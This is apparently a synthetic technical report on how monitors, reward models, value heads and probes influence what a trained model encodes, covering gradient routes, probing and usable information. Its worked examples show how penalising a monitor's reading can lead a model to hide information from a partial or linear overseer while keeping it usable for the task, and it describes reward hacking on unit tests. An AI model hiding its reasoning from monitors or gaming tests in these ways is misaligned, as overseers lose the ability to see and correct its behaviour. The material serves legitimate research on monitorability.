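# How the readers of a model's outputs shape what the model learns to encode

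## Readers, writers and what it means to encode something

Many AI systems consist of several parts, each working on what another part produces. During training, the part that receives an output often influences the part that produced it. For example, a language model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and the score is used to update the language model. Over many thousands of repetitions, the scoring program affects the model's answers and can also affect what information the model holds internally, and in what form. In this report, a writer is the part whose output or internal state something else takes in. A reader is any component or person that takes in that output or state and whose response affects training or serves to oversee the system. Neither term implies that the writer or reader has intentions.

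### A network, a loss and a score

The usual writer is a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same design that is small enough to describe in full. Their network, Othello-GPT, takes in the moves so far in a game of Othello and predicts a legal next move. Each of the 60 possible moves is a token. The network turns each move into a list of 512 numbers. Eight layers then run in sequence, each computing new lists from those of the layer before. A last step converts the final list into a score for each possible move. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular game are the network's activations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its lists, and only training changes them.

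Training starts from random weights. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's prediction was, and here it is large when the network gave a low probability to the move that came next. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how quickly the loss would rise. Training moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, then repeats with more games. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated games without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterward.

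This kind of training needs a correct continuation to compare with, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score, called the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many episodes it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. The rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the policy. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so.

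"High-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. One popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the standard from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers (64 per question in that work), and each answer *i* receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

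Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version, every token gets the same advantage as the answer it belongs to. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, typically between 20% and 80%. Whoever or whatever reads the answers, the reward treats two answers with the same score as interchangeable, however different the reasoning behind them.

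### Everything that reads one model

Suppose a developer is training a language model to repair software. Before editing any code, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which is called its chain of thought. Many things read this model, and they read it in different places.

The value head reads a model's activations to predict how much reward is still to come. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its simplest form as V = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations at the current token and w and b are the value head's own weights. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, counts an answer as good when it earns more reward than the value head predicted. The value head often shares all its layers with the policy, though some developers instead use a separate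 network, called a critic. GRPO uses neither a value head nor a critic.

A reward model reads finished text. To build one, the developer has people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then trains a network to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model then scores millions of answers that no person will look at. Human raters are readers too, though their judgments usually reach the policy through the reward model.

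When a task's result can be checked, a verifier can replace the reward model. The verifier checks whether an answer or argument is correct. For mathematics, it may compare the final number with the known answer. For the software repairs, it may run unit tests (small programs that check the code's output on known inputs) and return 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. A repair that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without fixing the bug would also score 1. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

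A monitor is a reader that searches outputs, reasoning text or activations for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious interactions, so the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. A second AI agent may also read the repair, to review it or build on it.

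Finally, the model reads its own output. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and inside a transformer information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed at a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token at the next step. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the chain of thought as working memory that the model has to use for any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps. This distinguishes it from a report written afterwards for someone else. Even so, parts of the chain of thought may be unintelligible to a person, and some of the relevant reasoning may happen outside it.

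### Present, extractable, used

A representation is the pattern of internal numbers, or the intermediate text, in which a model holds information about its input and plans. People have long disagreed about what the word means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, do not settle on a single definition. In the loosest sense they describe, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses also require the state to have a convenient format or to affect what the system does.

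"The model has this information" can mean that the information is present in the activations or text, that a given reader can extract it, or that the model uses it to produce its output. Much confusion comes from mixing up these meanings. In this report, activations or text encode information if they contain it, whether or not a given reader can extract it.

The three do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout can extract it. A rat in a maze might carry an easily readable record of the texture of the walls that plays no part in its search for food. The texture would matter if the rat started looking for a place to climb out. What is worth encoding therefore depends on the task, which includes any reader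 that gives out rewards.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give extraction a mathematical form. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to some reader. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error (measured as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth) that the reader can achieve in guessing Y without help, and H_V(Y|X) the smallest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

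I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Claude Shannon's theory, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans. A reader who cannot break the cipher can use almost none of it. Decrypting the messages increases the usable information, although in Shannon's theory no processing of a message can add information to it.

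So a writer can change how much information a reader can use without changing how much it encodes. It can increase the usable amount, as decryption does, or reduce it, as encryption does. Because V belongs to the reader, the amount of usable information in a model's activations is defined only relative to a particular kind of reader.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The standard way to test extraction is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on many inputs for which the property is known, records the activations at some layer, then trains the probe on part of them and tests it on the rest. The model's weights don't change during this process. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers of its own.

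A high score shows that the information is present and that this kind of reader can extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a low score is ambiguous because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak. A stronger probe is the obvious remedy, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself never uses.

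Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to predict whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they reached on a network with random weights, and the researchers concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. They still failed about a quarter of the time on the random network, which is good evidence that the trained network, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed to work out the board state.

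A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Its accuracy was 99.6%, against about 75% for a linear probe that classified discs as black or white. The network was encoding discs as "mine" and "yours". Since the players alternate, a pattern that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next, and a fixed weighted sum can't reverse its sign from turn to turn. The network did represent the board linearly, but the earlier linear probes used the wrong labels. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher described the right information in the wrong terms, as well as because the information is absent or the probe is too weak.

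None of this yet shows that the network uses the representation. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes to match. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" pattern for a chosen square to the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. So the network does use its board representation, but perhaps not for everything. Later in the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, which suggests that it also uses some shortcut.

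What a full-sized language model encodes can differ greatly from what its output shows. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which a model had written a false answer and probes recovered the correct one from its activations.

### Readers that watch and readers that train

The same distinctions apply to text. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer a property of a model's behaviour from what it is shown. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates it from faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. Monitorability therefore concerns extraction, while faithfulness is closer to use. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a common score that multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72,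 while one that flags everything scores zero. The paper treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, which seems too strong. On Xu and colleagues' account, the score depends on both the model and the monitor, and a better monitor might extract more from the same text.

The quantity has become a practical concern. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in it for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models.

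In the experiments in *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor checked the chain of thought of OpenAI's reasoning models for reward hacking. At first, it had no effect on the model being monitored. The researchers then made its verdict part of the reward, so the model's weights came to depend on what the monitor flagged, even though the monitor's task was the same. The two arrangements differ in whether a different verdict would have led to different weights. It would have for value heads, reward models and verifiers, which are designed to influence training, but not for the Othello probes, whose outputs were never fed back to the network.

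Some readers that appear only to observe a model also influence its training. Korbak and colleagues describe developers who keep a monitor out of the reward but use its findings to fix training tasks that a model has learned to exploit. Over several training runs, those findings help select which kinds of reasoning survive. Raters who can see the chain of thought may also judge the answers differently, and training a reward model on their ratings passes that difference on.

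Once a reader's verdict affects the writer's weights, training favours any change that improves the verdict. The writer may come to encode the relevant information in a form that the reader extracts more easily, stop encoding it, or keep encoding and using it in a form or place that this reader cannot access. The last two can be indistinguishable to the reader. Which of these changes does each kind of reader cause, and under what conditions?

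## How a reader's signal reaches the writer

A reader's effect on a writer depends partly on how the reader's response affects the writer's weights. There are four common routes. The reader and writer can share layers, the reader can pass a gradient back through the message, it can return only a reward, or its evaluation can determine which examples the writer trains on. The routes differ in how much they convey about the reader, and a developer needs different measures to block each one.

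### Two heads on a shared trunk

Many networks compute one set of activations and feed it to several small output layers. These output layers are the heads, and the layers they share are the trunk. A language model that shares its layers with a value head has this design. Let z be the trunk's activations, θ its weights, and L₁ and L₂ the losses of the two heads. If the developer minimises L₁ + kL₂, where k sets how much the second head counts, the gradient in the trunk is

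∂(L₁ + kL₂)/∂θ = (∂L₁/∂z + k ∂L₂/∂z) · ∂z/∂θ

The term ∂L₁/∂z is how quickly the first head's loss rises as each activation rises, and ∂z/∂θ is how quickly the activations change with the weights. The heads' gradients add, so the trunk changes quickly where the gradients agree and hardly at all where they cancel.

For a linear value head, V = w · z + c, with squared error (V − R)², the gradient with respect to the activations z is 2(V − R)w. Each update therefore pushes the activations along w, the value head's weights, in proportion to its error. The reader's signal thus reflects how wrong the value head was, which activations it relies on, and which way each would have to move to correct the error.

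A developer can also reverse the sign of one head's gradient before it enters the trunk. The head still improves at its task, but the trunk changes to make that task harder. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of head on one image encoder (a network that turns an image into a representation). One head learns to classify the images, and its gradient makes the class easier to extract. Several others are trained to predict arbitrary labels, and their reversed gradients remove the details they would need to do so.

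### A gradient through the message

If the writer and reader are separate networks, the same rule works across the gap, provided that what passes between them is a list of continuous numbers. With m for the message and L for the reader's loss,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) calls this the pathwise derivative when the computation also includes random noise. Computing it requires the reader's derivatives, so the developer must have access to the reader's internals, and the reader must respond smoothly to small changes in the message, unlike a unit test that returns pass or fail.

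Ordinary text also stops the gradient from reaching the writer, because a small change in the writer's weights either leaves a token as it was or swaps it for another. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a system that turns brain recordings of people attempting to speak into text. Two language-model agents each draft a transcription, and a third, the arbiter, writes the final one. For each position in its draft, an agent takes its 16 most probable tokens and sends the arbiter the probability-weighted average of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) instead of the chosen token. This message changes smoothly with the agent's weights, so the gradient of the arbiter's error can reach both agents and the networks that process the recordings. The message also keeps information about the less probable candidates, which a text draft leaves out.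 The gradient is still partial, because the method treats the drafted words and the choice of 16 candidates as fixed.

For part of the training, Zhang and colleagues freeze components downstream of the ones they are updating. The frozen components still pass gradients upstream, because calculating how the loss depends on the message doesn't require changing the reader. Freezing a reader therefore keeps its weights fixed but doesn't stop its signal from reaching the writer.

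*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much continuous messages help language models. Several agents worked on a problem in sequence, passing on their key-value caches, the numbers a transformer stores about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. The comparison was with agents that exchanged text and had the same training examples. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 60.1% with caches and 53.5% with text. On one year's AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, accuracy was 76.7% with either method. On the next year's, it was 56.7% with caches and 50.0% with text, a difference of two problems.

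It is less clear whether this measures a reader's effect on a writer. The paper's formulas carry gradients through every agent, but its diagram of the procedure shows the earlier agents producing their caches without gradient updates and only the last agent being trained. If the diagram is accurate, much of the gain could come from a reader learning to use a richer message.

### A reward and nothing else

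Most readers of a language model's answers return only a score. Suppose the writer produces message m with probability p(m) and the reader gives it reward R(m). The expected reward is the sum of p(m)R(m) over all possible messages. Only p depends on the writer's weights, so the gradient is the sum of R(m)∇p(m), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to those weights. Since ∇p = p∇log p, this sum is an average over messages that the writer actually produces:

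∇E[R] = E[(R − b) ∇log p(m)]

The number b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged but usually greatly reduces the noise. The average doesn't change because probabilities sum to 1, which makes the expected value of ∇log p zero. GRPO's advantages follow this pattern, with the group's mean reward as b.

The reader enters this formula only through R, which needn't be differentiable, so the reader can be a person, a program or a network behind someone else's interface. However, Schulman and colleagues note that this estimate tends to have higher variance than the pathwise one when both apply, and that its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. A long answer contains thousands of sampled tokens, and a single score doesn't show which of them mattered.

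When both methods apply to the same objective, they give the same gradient on average. A reader that returns only a reward therefore does not by itself push the writer toward a different result. But the writer needs many more attempts to reach the same result, and it can learn only about messages it happens to produce.

By rough estimates, each attempt conveys little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts ordinary text prediction, which yields a loss at every token, with reinforcement learning, which may yield one yes or no after hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a smaller case, described in *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on of about 3 million weights worked as well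 as training all of the model's 8 billion, which fits the idea that there was little to absorb. But a small amount of information can still have a large effect on behaviour. If the reward falls every time an answer contains a certain kind of sentence, it won't take many bits to remove those sentences.

### RIAL and DIAL

In an early experiment, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared learning from reward with learning from the message gradient. They trained small teams of networks that had to develop a code to earn a shared reward. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each network learned to estimate the future reward from each possible message and usually sent the message with the highest estimate. This algorithm differs from the policy gradient, but the sender still learns only from reward. In differentiable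 inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's message during training was a real number passed directly to the receiver, and the gradient of the receiver's error passed back through it to the sender. After training, the message became a single bit, 1 if the number was positive and 0 otherwise.

In one task, two networks each saw a handwritten digit, exchanged one bit per step, and had to name the other's digit at the end. Only four of the bits arrived in time to be useful, enough to distinguish 16 possibilities. RIAL failed to learn the task. DIAL, with both networks sharing one set of weights, found a four-bit code for the digits and reached the best possible performance.

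The results were closer in a task based on a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. With three prisoners, every version of both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL with shared weights did so much sooner than RIAL. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best, while DIAL without shared weights did about as well as RIAL. The message gradient clearly helped, but weight sharing also mattered.

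Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's difficulty with a simpler game. The sender sees a random bit s₁ and sends one bit. The receiver sees this message and another random bit s₂, then picks an action a. The reward is (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a). Until the sender and receiver share a code, the receiver's action is unrelated to s₁, so every message earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The average reward is zero for either message, so RIAL's updates don't favor either one on average. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the contributions from the +1 and −1 outcomes don't cancel. They indicate how to change the message for a given s₁ to reduce the receiver's error.

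That error is the receiver's error in predicting the reward, which is not quite the same as the reward. DIAL's sender can reduce it by making the reward easier to predict, even before the receiver has learned to act on the message. RIAL and DIAL therefore differ both in what the signal the sender learns from measures and in how much detail it carries, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

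The code that DIAL learned depended on the channel as well as the receiver. Rounding each message to a bit destroys anything the sender has encoded in small differences between numbers, so DIAL needed random noise added to the messages during training. In the prisoner task, messages clustered in the middle of the range when training had no noise. With noise, they split into two well-separated groups, which survive the rounding.

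### Selection of training data

A reader can also influence a writer by deciding what it trains on. The developer samples many answers, keeps those that the reader accepts, and trains the model to predict them in the ordinary way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several well-known methods of this kind, including STaR and ReST. If A is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the update, apart from a constant factor, is

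E[A ∇log p(m)]

When the samples come from the current model, this is the policy gradient with A as the reward and a baseline of zero. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the general forms of the fine-tuning gradient and the policy gradient. Fine-tuning averages ∇log p over a fixed set of answers, while the policy gradient averages it over the model's own samples, weighted by reward.

The samples often come from an older version of the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that training on the accepted samples still maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof writes the expected reward as an average over the old model's answers, each weighted by u, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and then applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. The two sides are equal at u = 1, so the first step of training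 goes in the same direction as the policy gradient. The bound gets looser as the new model moves away from the old one.

Leaving out rejected answers has the practical advantage of putting a lower bound on the loss. A loss that makes bad answers less probable can keep falling without limit as log p approaches minus infinity, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes this as a cause of catastrophic failure in training. But the model also gets less information about the reader, because the training data doesn't include what the rejected answers got wrong or how narrowly they failed.

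Selection is also easy to overlook because the reader may have filtered the data months before training, and the training code may not mention the filtering. When developers use a monitor's findings to choose which tasks to keep, they are selecting indirectly.

### What a stop-gradient cuts

*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines a stop-gradient as an operation that passes its input on unchanged but has a gradient of zero. Putting one between a trunk and its second head turns that head into a probe. The head still receives the same activations and can go on learning, but the term k ∂L₂/∂z disappears from the trunk's gradient. A stop-gradient between a message and its reader removes ∂L/∂m in the same way.

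A stop-gradient does not block a reader's influence through rewards or selection, because neither uses the reader's derivatives. In the formula that Schulman and colleagues derive, the losses downstream of a random choice are constants, fixed at their sampled values. The policy gradient in effect already has a stop-gradient on the reward R, but the reader still influences the writer because R multiplies ∇log p. So if a developer puts a monitor behind a stop-gradient and then adds its score to the reward, the monitor can still influence the model. To isolate the model from the monitor, the developer would have to keep the monitor's outputs out of both the reward and the choice of training data.

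Systems often have several routes open at once. Schulman and colleagues prove a general formula in which the total gradient is the sum of one term for each random choice that the weights affect directly and one for each smooth path from the weights to a cost. Cutting one path therefore leaves the other routes open. For instance, a value head behind a stop-gradient can still supply the baseline b, which changes how noisy the policy's updates are but not their average direction, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the choice being evaluated.

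### A worked example

The routes determine what information the writer gets and how noisy it is. Where training ends up depends sharply on the loss, as a small example shows. Let a and b be two independent numerical properties of the input, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (This b is not the baseline.) The trunk can pass on only one number, z = a cos φ + b sin φ, so the angle φ sets the mixture. One head estimates a by multiplying z by the best constant, and the other estimates b in the same way.

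Let s = cos² φ. The first head recovers a share s of the variance of a and has an average squared error of 1 − s. The second recovers 1 − s of the variance of b and has an error of s. If the heads count in the loss with weights 1 and k, the total is

L = (1 − s) + ks = 1 − (1 − k)s

This is a straight line in s, so the minimum is at one end. If k is below 1, the trunk encodes only a. If k is above 1, it encodes only b. Even at k = 0.9 the second head gets nothing, so the trunk does not divide its capacity in proportion to the weights. This result depends on the trunk having room for only one number, since a trunk that could pass on two would encode both facts for any positive k. It also depends on the trunk and heads being linear. A nonlinear trunk could interleave the digits of a and b in a single number, and a nonlinear head could separate them.

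Now give the writer two numbers, line 1 and line 2, and a task whose reader sees both lines and needs both facts. An overseer also tries to recover b, and the loss includes a penalty of m times r, the share of b's variance that the overseer recovers. Suppose first that the overseer sees both lines and is as capable as the task's reader. The two then recover the same share of b. The writer can vary that share by mixing b with random noise, and with a fully encoded the loss is

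L = (1 − r) + mr

If m is below 1, the best choice is r = 1, so the writer encodes b in full and incurs the penalty. If m is above 1, the best choice is r = 0, and the writer drops b even though the task suffers. The writer cannot keep b useful for the task while hiding it from the overseer, because the same information is available to both.

The outcome is very different if the overseer sees only line 1. Suppose training starts with a mixed code, with (a + b)/√2 on line 1 and (a − b)/√2 on line 2. The task's reader can recover both facts exactly, while the overseer recovers half the variance of b, for a penalty of m/2. If the writer instead puts a on line 1 and b on line 2, the task's reader still recovers both facts exactly and the penalty is zero, so any positive m favours this change. The overseer's reading of b falls to zero, just as it would if the writer had dropped b, and the two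 cases can't be distinguished from line 1 alone.

A fixed linear probe has the same problem even if it sees both lines. It computes one weighted sum of them, and the writer can move b to the combination at right angles to that sum. The overseer that saw both lines avoided this only because the example assumed it always reads the current code as well as possible. In practice, that would require retraining it as the writer changes.

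A gradient from the overseer points directly toward the new arrangement. If the writer receives only a reward, training can still find the arrangement, as long as the writer's codes vary enough that some hide b better than others. If no signal from the overseer's reading reaches the writer, m is effectively zero and the mixed code is already as good as any other.

### Usable information and the reader's abilities

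The share r measures how much of b a linear reader can use. It is a special case of what Xu and colleagues call V-information, written I_V(X → Y), which is the information in X about Y that a reader can use when limited to the prediction rules in V. Their definition requires that the reader be able to ignore X, so seeing X can never make the best prediction worse.

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors and a fixed error variance of one half, V-information equals the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. The facts in the worked example have variance 1, so the V-information about b is r.

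One reader can recover everything a message carries about a target while another recovers nothing. Let y be a fair random bit that the task rewards the writer for conveying, and let u be an independent coin flip. The writer sends the pair (u, u XOR y), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The pairs 00 and 11 mean that y is 0, and 01 and 10 mean that y is 1. An unrestricted reader can compare the two bits and get y every time, so for that reader the message holds 1 bit of usable information. For a linear reader it holds 0 bits, because neither bit of the message is correlated with y, so the best weight on each is zero and the best prediction is always 50%.

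If the task's reader can compute XOR and the overseer is linear, this code fully satisfies the task and incurs no penalty, even though the overseer sees the whole message. A difference in ability has the same effect here as the difference in access did earlier. An overseer that sees only half the message would learn nothing from it, however much computing power it had, because each half alone is a fair coin flip. Shannon information limits how well any reader can predict, and therefore how much a monitor can gain from reasoning text.

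What, then, is the best representation for a given reader? An older answer, the information bottleneck, looks for a representation Z with as much Shannon information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the input X. By that standard, a representation that a linear classifier can separate is no better than a scrambled version that it can't. Dubois and colleagues replace Shannon's measure with V-information for the family of classifiers that will read Z. Their decodable information bottleneck minimises

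L = −I_V(Z → Y) + β I_V(Z → N)

where N stands for arbitrary labels within a class, such as a random division of the cat pictures into two groups, and β sets the balance. The first term makes the true label easy to extract. The second removes anything that would let the classifier tell one cat from another, which is the job of the heads with reversed gradients. If the label is fully determined by the input and Z is ideal in both respects, they prove that every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible will also have the lowest achievable loss on new data.

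Their first test varied the width of the reader, in this case an image classifier. They trained image encoders for classifiers of various widths on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers of various widths on each encoder's output. Each classifier did best with an encoder trained for its own width. Results were worst when the encoder had been trained for a much wider classifier than the one reading it. The narrower classifier couldn't separate the classes, even though the label information was present in a form suited to a more capable reader. In signalling games, too, a speaker's success depends on what the listener has learned to decode.

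The second term did roughly what the theory predicts. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, raising β steadily narrowed the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, though at high values the encoder also began to lose label information. When the researchers laid handwritten digits over the photographs as a distraction, raising β made the digits harder for a classifier in V to identify. The researchers also searched for the worst-case classifier, one that fits the training images but does as badly as possible on new ones. Its loss was 10.23 with no special measures and 1.41 with the decodable bottleneck. Aiming the second term at a weaker family of readers gave 1.54, and aiming it at a stronger one gave 1.94. In theory the stronger target should have worked just as well, but V-information is harder to estimate for a richer family.

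Dubois and colleagues then examined 562 image networks that had all fitted their training data. They measured how easily each network's later layers could pick out arbitrary labels from an intermediate representation. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the drop in accuracy on new images, compared with 0.39 for the best of the four established measures they tried. The result is suggestive, but a version of the measure for a stronger family unexpectedly did slightly better than the matched one. The practical gain is also modest outside the two-stage setting. In ordinary training, the method did a little worse than dropout, the standard technique of switching off random activations.

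All of these tests judged the encoder by how well it served its reader, but Xu and colleagues studied encoders meant to keep something from a reader. Researchers working on fair representations often train an encoder against a network trained to recover a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and stop when that network fails. Xu and colleagues trained encoders this way against several families of neural networks, on three datasets common in fairness research, and then tested whether each family could recover the attribute from every encoder's output. The encoders generally hid the attribute from the family they had trained against, but other families could still recover it.

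## Value heads and the features they demand

Predicting reward requires different information than choosing an action does, so sharing layers with a value head can change which features a policy learns. Researchers have measured this effect in video games and simulated control tasks.

### Where the two gradients meet

In actor-critic training, the actor is the policy and the critic is either a value head or a separate value network. PPO trains the actor to maximise

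J = E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â) + βH]

Here ρ is the current probability of the chosen action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data, and Â is the action's estimated advantage. H measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and including it with a small weight β encourages exploration. The clip function keeps each round of updates small by limiting ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action (Â above 0) by more than 20% adds nothing more to J, and neither does lowering the probability of a bad action by more than 20%.

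The critic minimises the average of (V(o) − V̂)², where o is the observation and V̂ is a target based on the rewards that followed. Its predictions also enter the advantage:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on actual rewards rather than the critic's predictions.

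When the actor and critic share a trunk, the critic's gradient is added to the actor's there. Giving each its own network removes the critic's gradient from the actor, but the critic can still influence what the actor learns because its predictions are used to compute the advantage estimate Â, which scales every policy update.

### From shared networks to separate ones

The usual argument for sharing a network between the policy and value heads is that the policy gradient is noisy, especially when the input is an image, while the value loss gives a steadier signal for learning useful features. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) found that sharing was critical in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels, but also that the policy and value objectives could interfere with each other.

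Their method, PPG, keeps separate networks but gives the policy network an extra value head. After every 32 policy updates, an auxiliary phase trains this head and the rest of the policy network on value prediction, with a penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities. The extra head serves only to improve the policy's features, and nothing uses its predictions. PPG needed less data than PPO in nearly every game. A single-network version, which used a stop-gradient to prevent the value loss from changing the trunk outside the auxiliary phase, did almost as well.

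A year later, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that value features could also hurt generalization. They describe two levels of the game Ninja whose opening frames differ only in background and colours. The best action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The only reward is 10 points at the end, so with a discount of 0.999 per step, the opening frames are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing relevant in the frame explains the difference, so the critic can predict it only by recognising the level, for instance from its black or blue background. If the policy shares those features, it may depend on them and fail on levels with other backgrounds.

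Agents trained on more levels had a higher value loss and did better on unseen levels, but this is weak evidence because having more levels could cause both. A more direct test kept a separate critic and changed only what the policy network had to predict alongside its actions. On four games, predicting the value led to worse results on unseen levels than predicting the advantage, which depends less on the level's length.

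Across all 16 games, with PPO's score set at 100, the advantage-predicting method scored 162 on unseen levels, against 152 for PPG. PPG scored higher on the training levels, 145 to 131. Raileanu and Fergus also trained the policy's features to prevent another network from identifying which of two observations came first in a game. This raised the score on unseen levels only from 162.3 to 163.7, well within the variation between runs.

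### What the actor and critic encode when they separate

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Some agents had a shared trunk, and others had separate actor and critic networks. At the end of training, the researchers estimated four quantities from the agents' features. In the table, Z stands for the features at one step and Z′ for those at the next, L for the level, V for the discounted reward that followed, and A for the action taken. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The percentages compare each separate network with the shared trunk.

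| Information measured | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in, I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward, I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next, I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
| How features at one step relate to those at the next, I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

After the actor and critic were separated, the actor's features held more information about actions and less about the level, while the critic's did the reverse. The actor's features also lost almost all information about the actor's features at the next step, while the critic's gained a great deal about its own.

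The change in level information matters because Garcin and colleagues, building on an earlier result, derive a limit on overfitting from it. The gap between average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z_A; L) / |L|)

where Z_A is the actor's features, |L| is the number of training levels and D bounds the range of possible values. All else equal, a 20% fall in level information lowers this limit by about 11%, though the actual gap need not shrink by as much.

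The percentages are estimated from distances between nearby points in feature space, so they may reflect how prominently the features separate the levels as well as how much information the features contain. For high-dimensional game images, the estimated information is sometimes lower for the image than for the features computed from it, which is impossible for the true quantities.

### The assembly line

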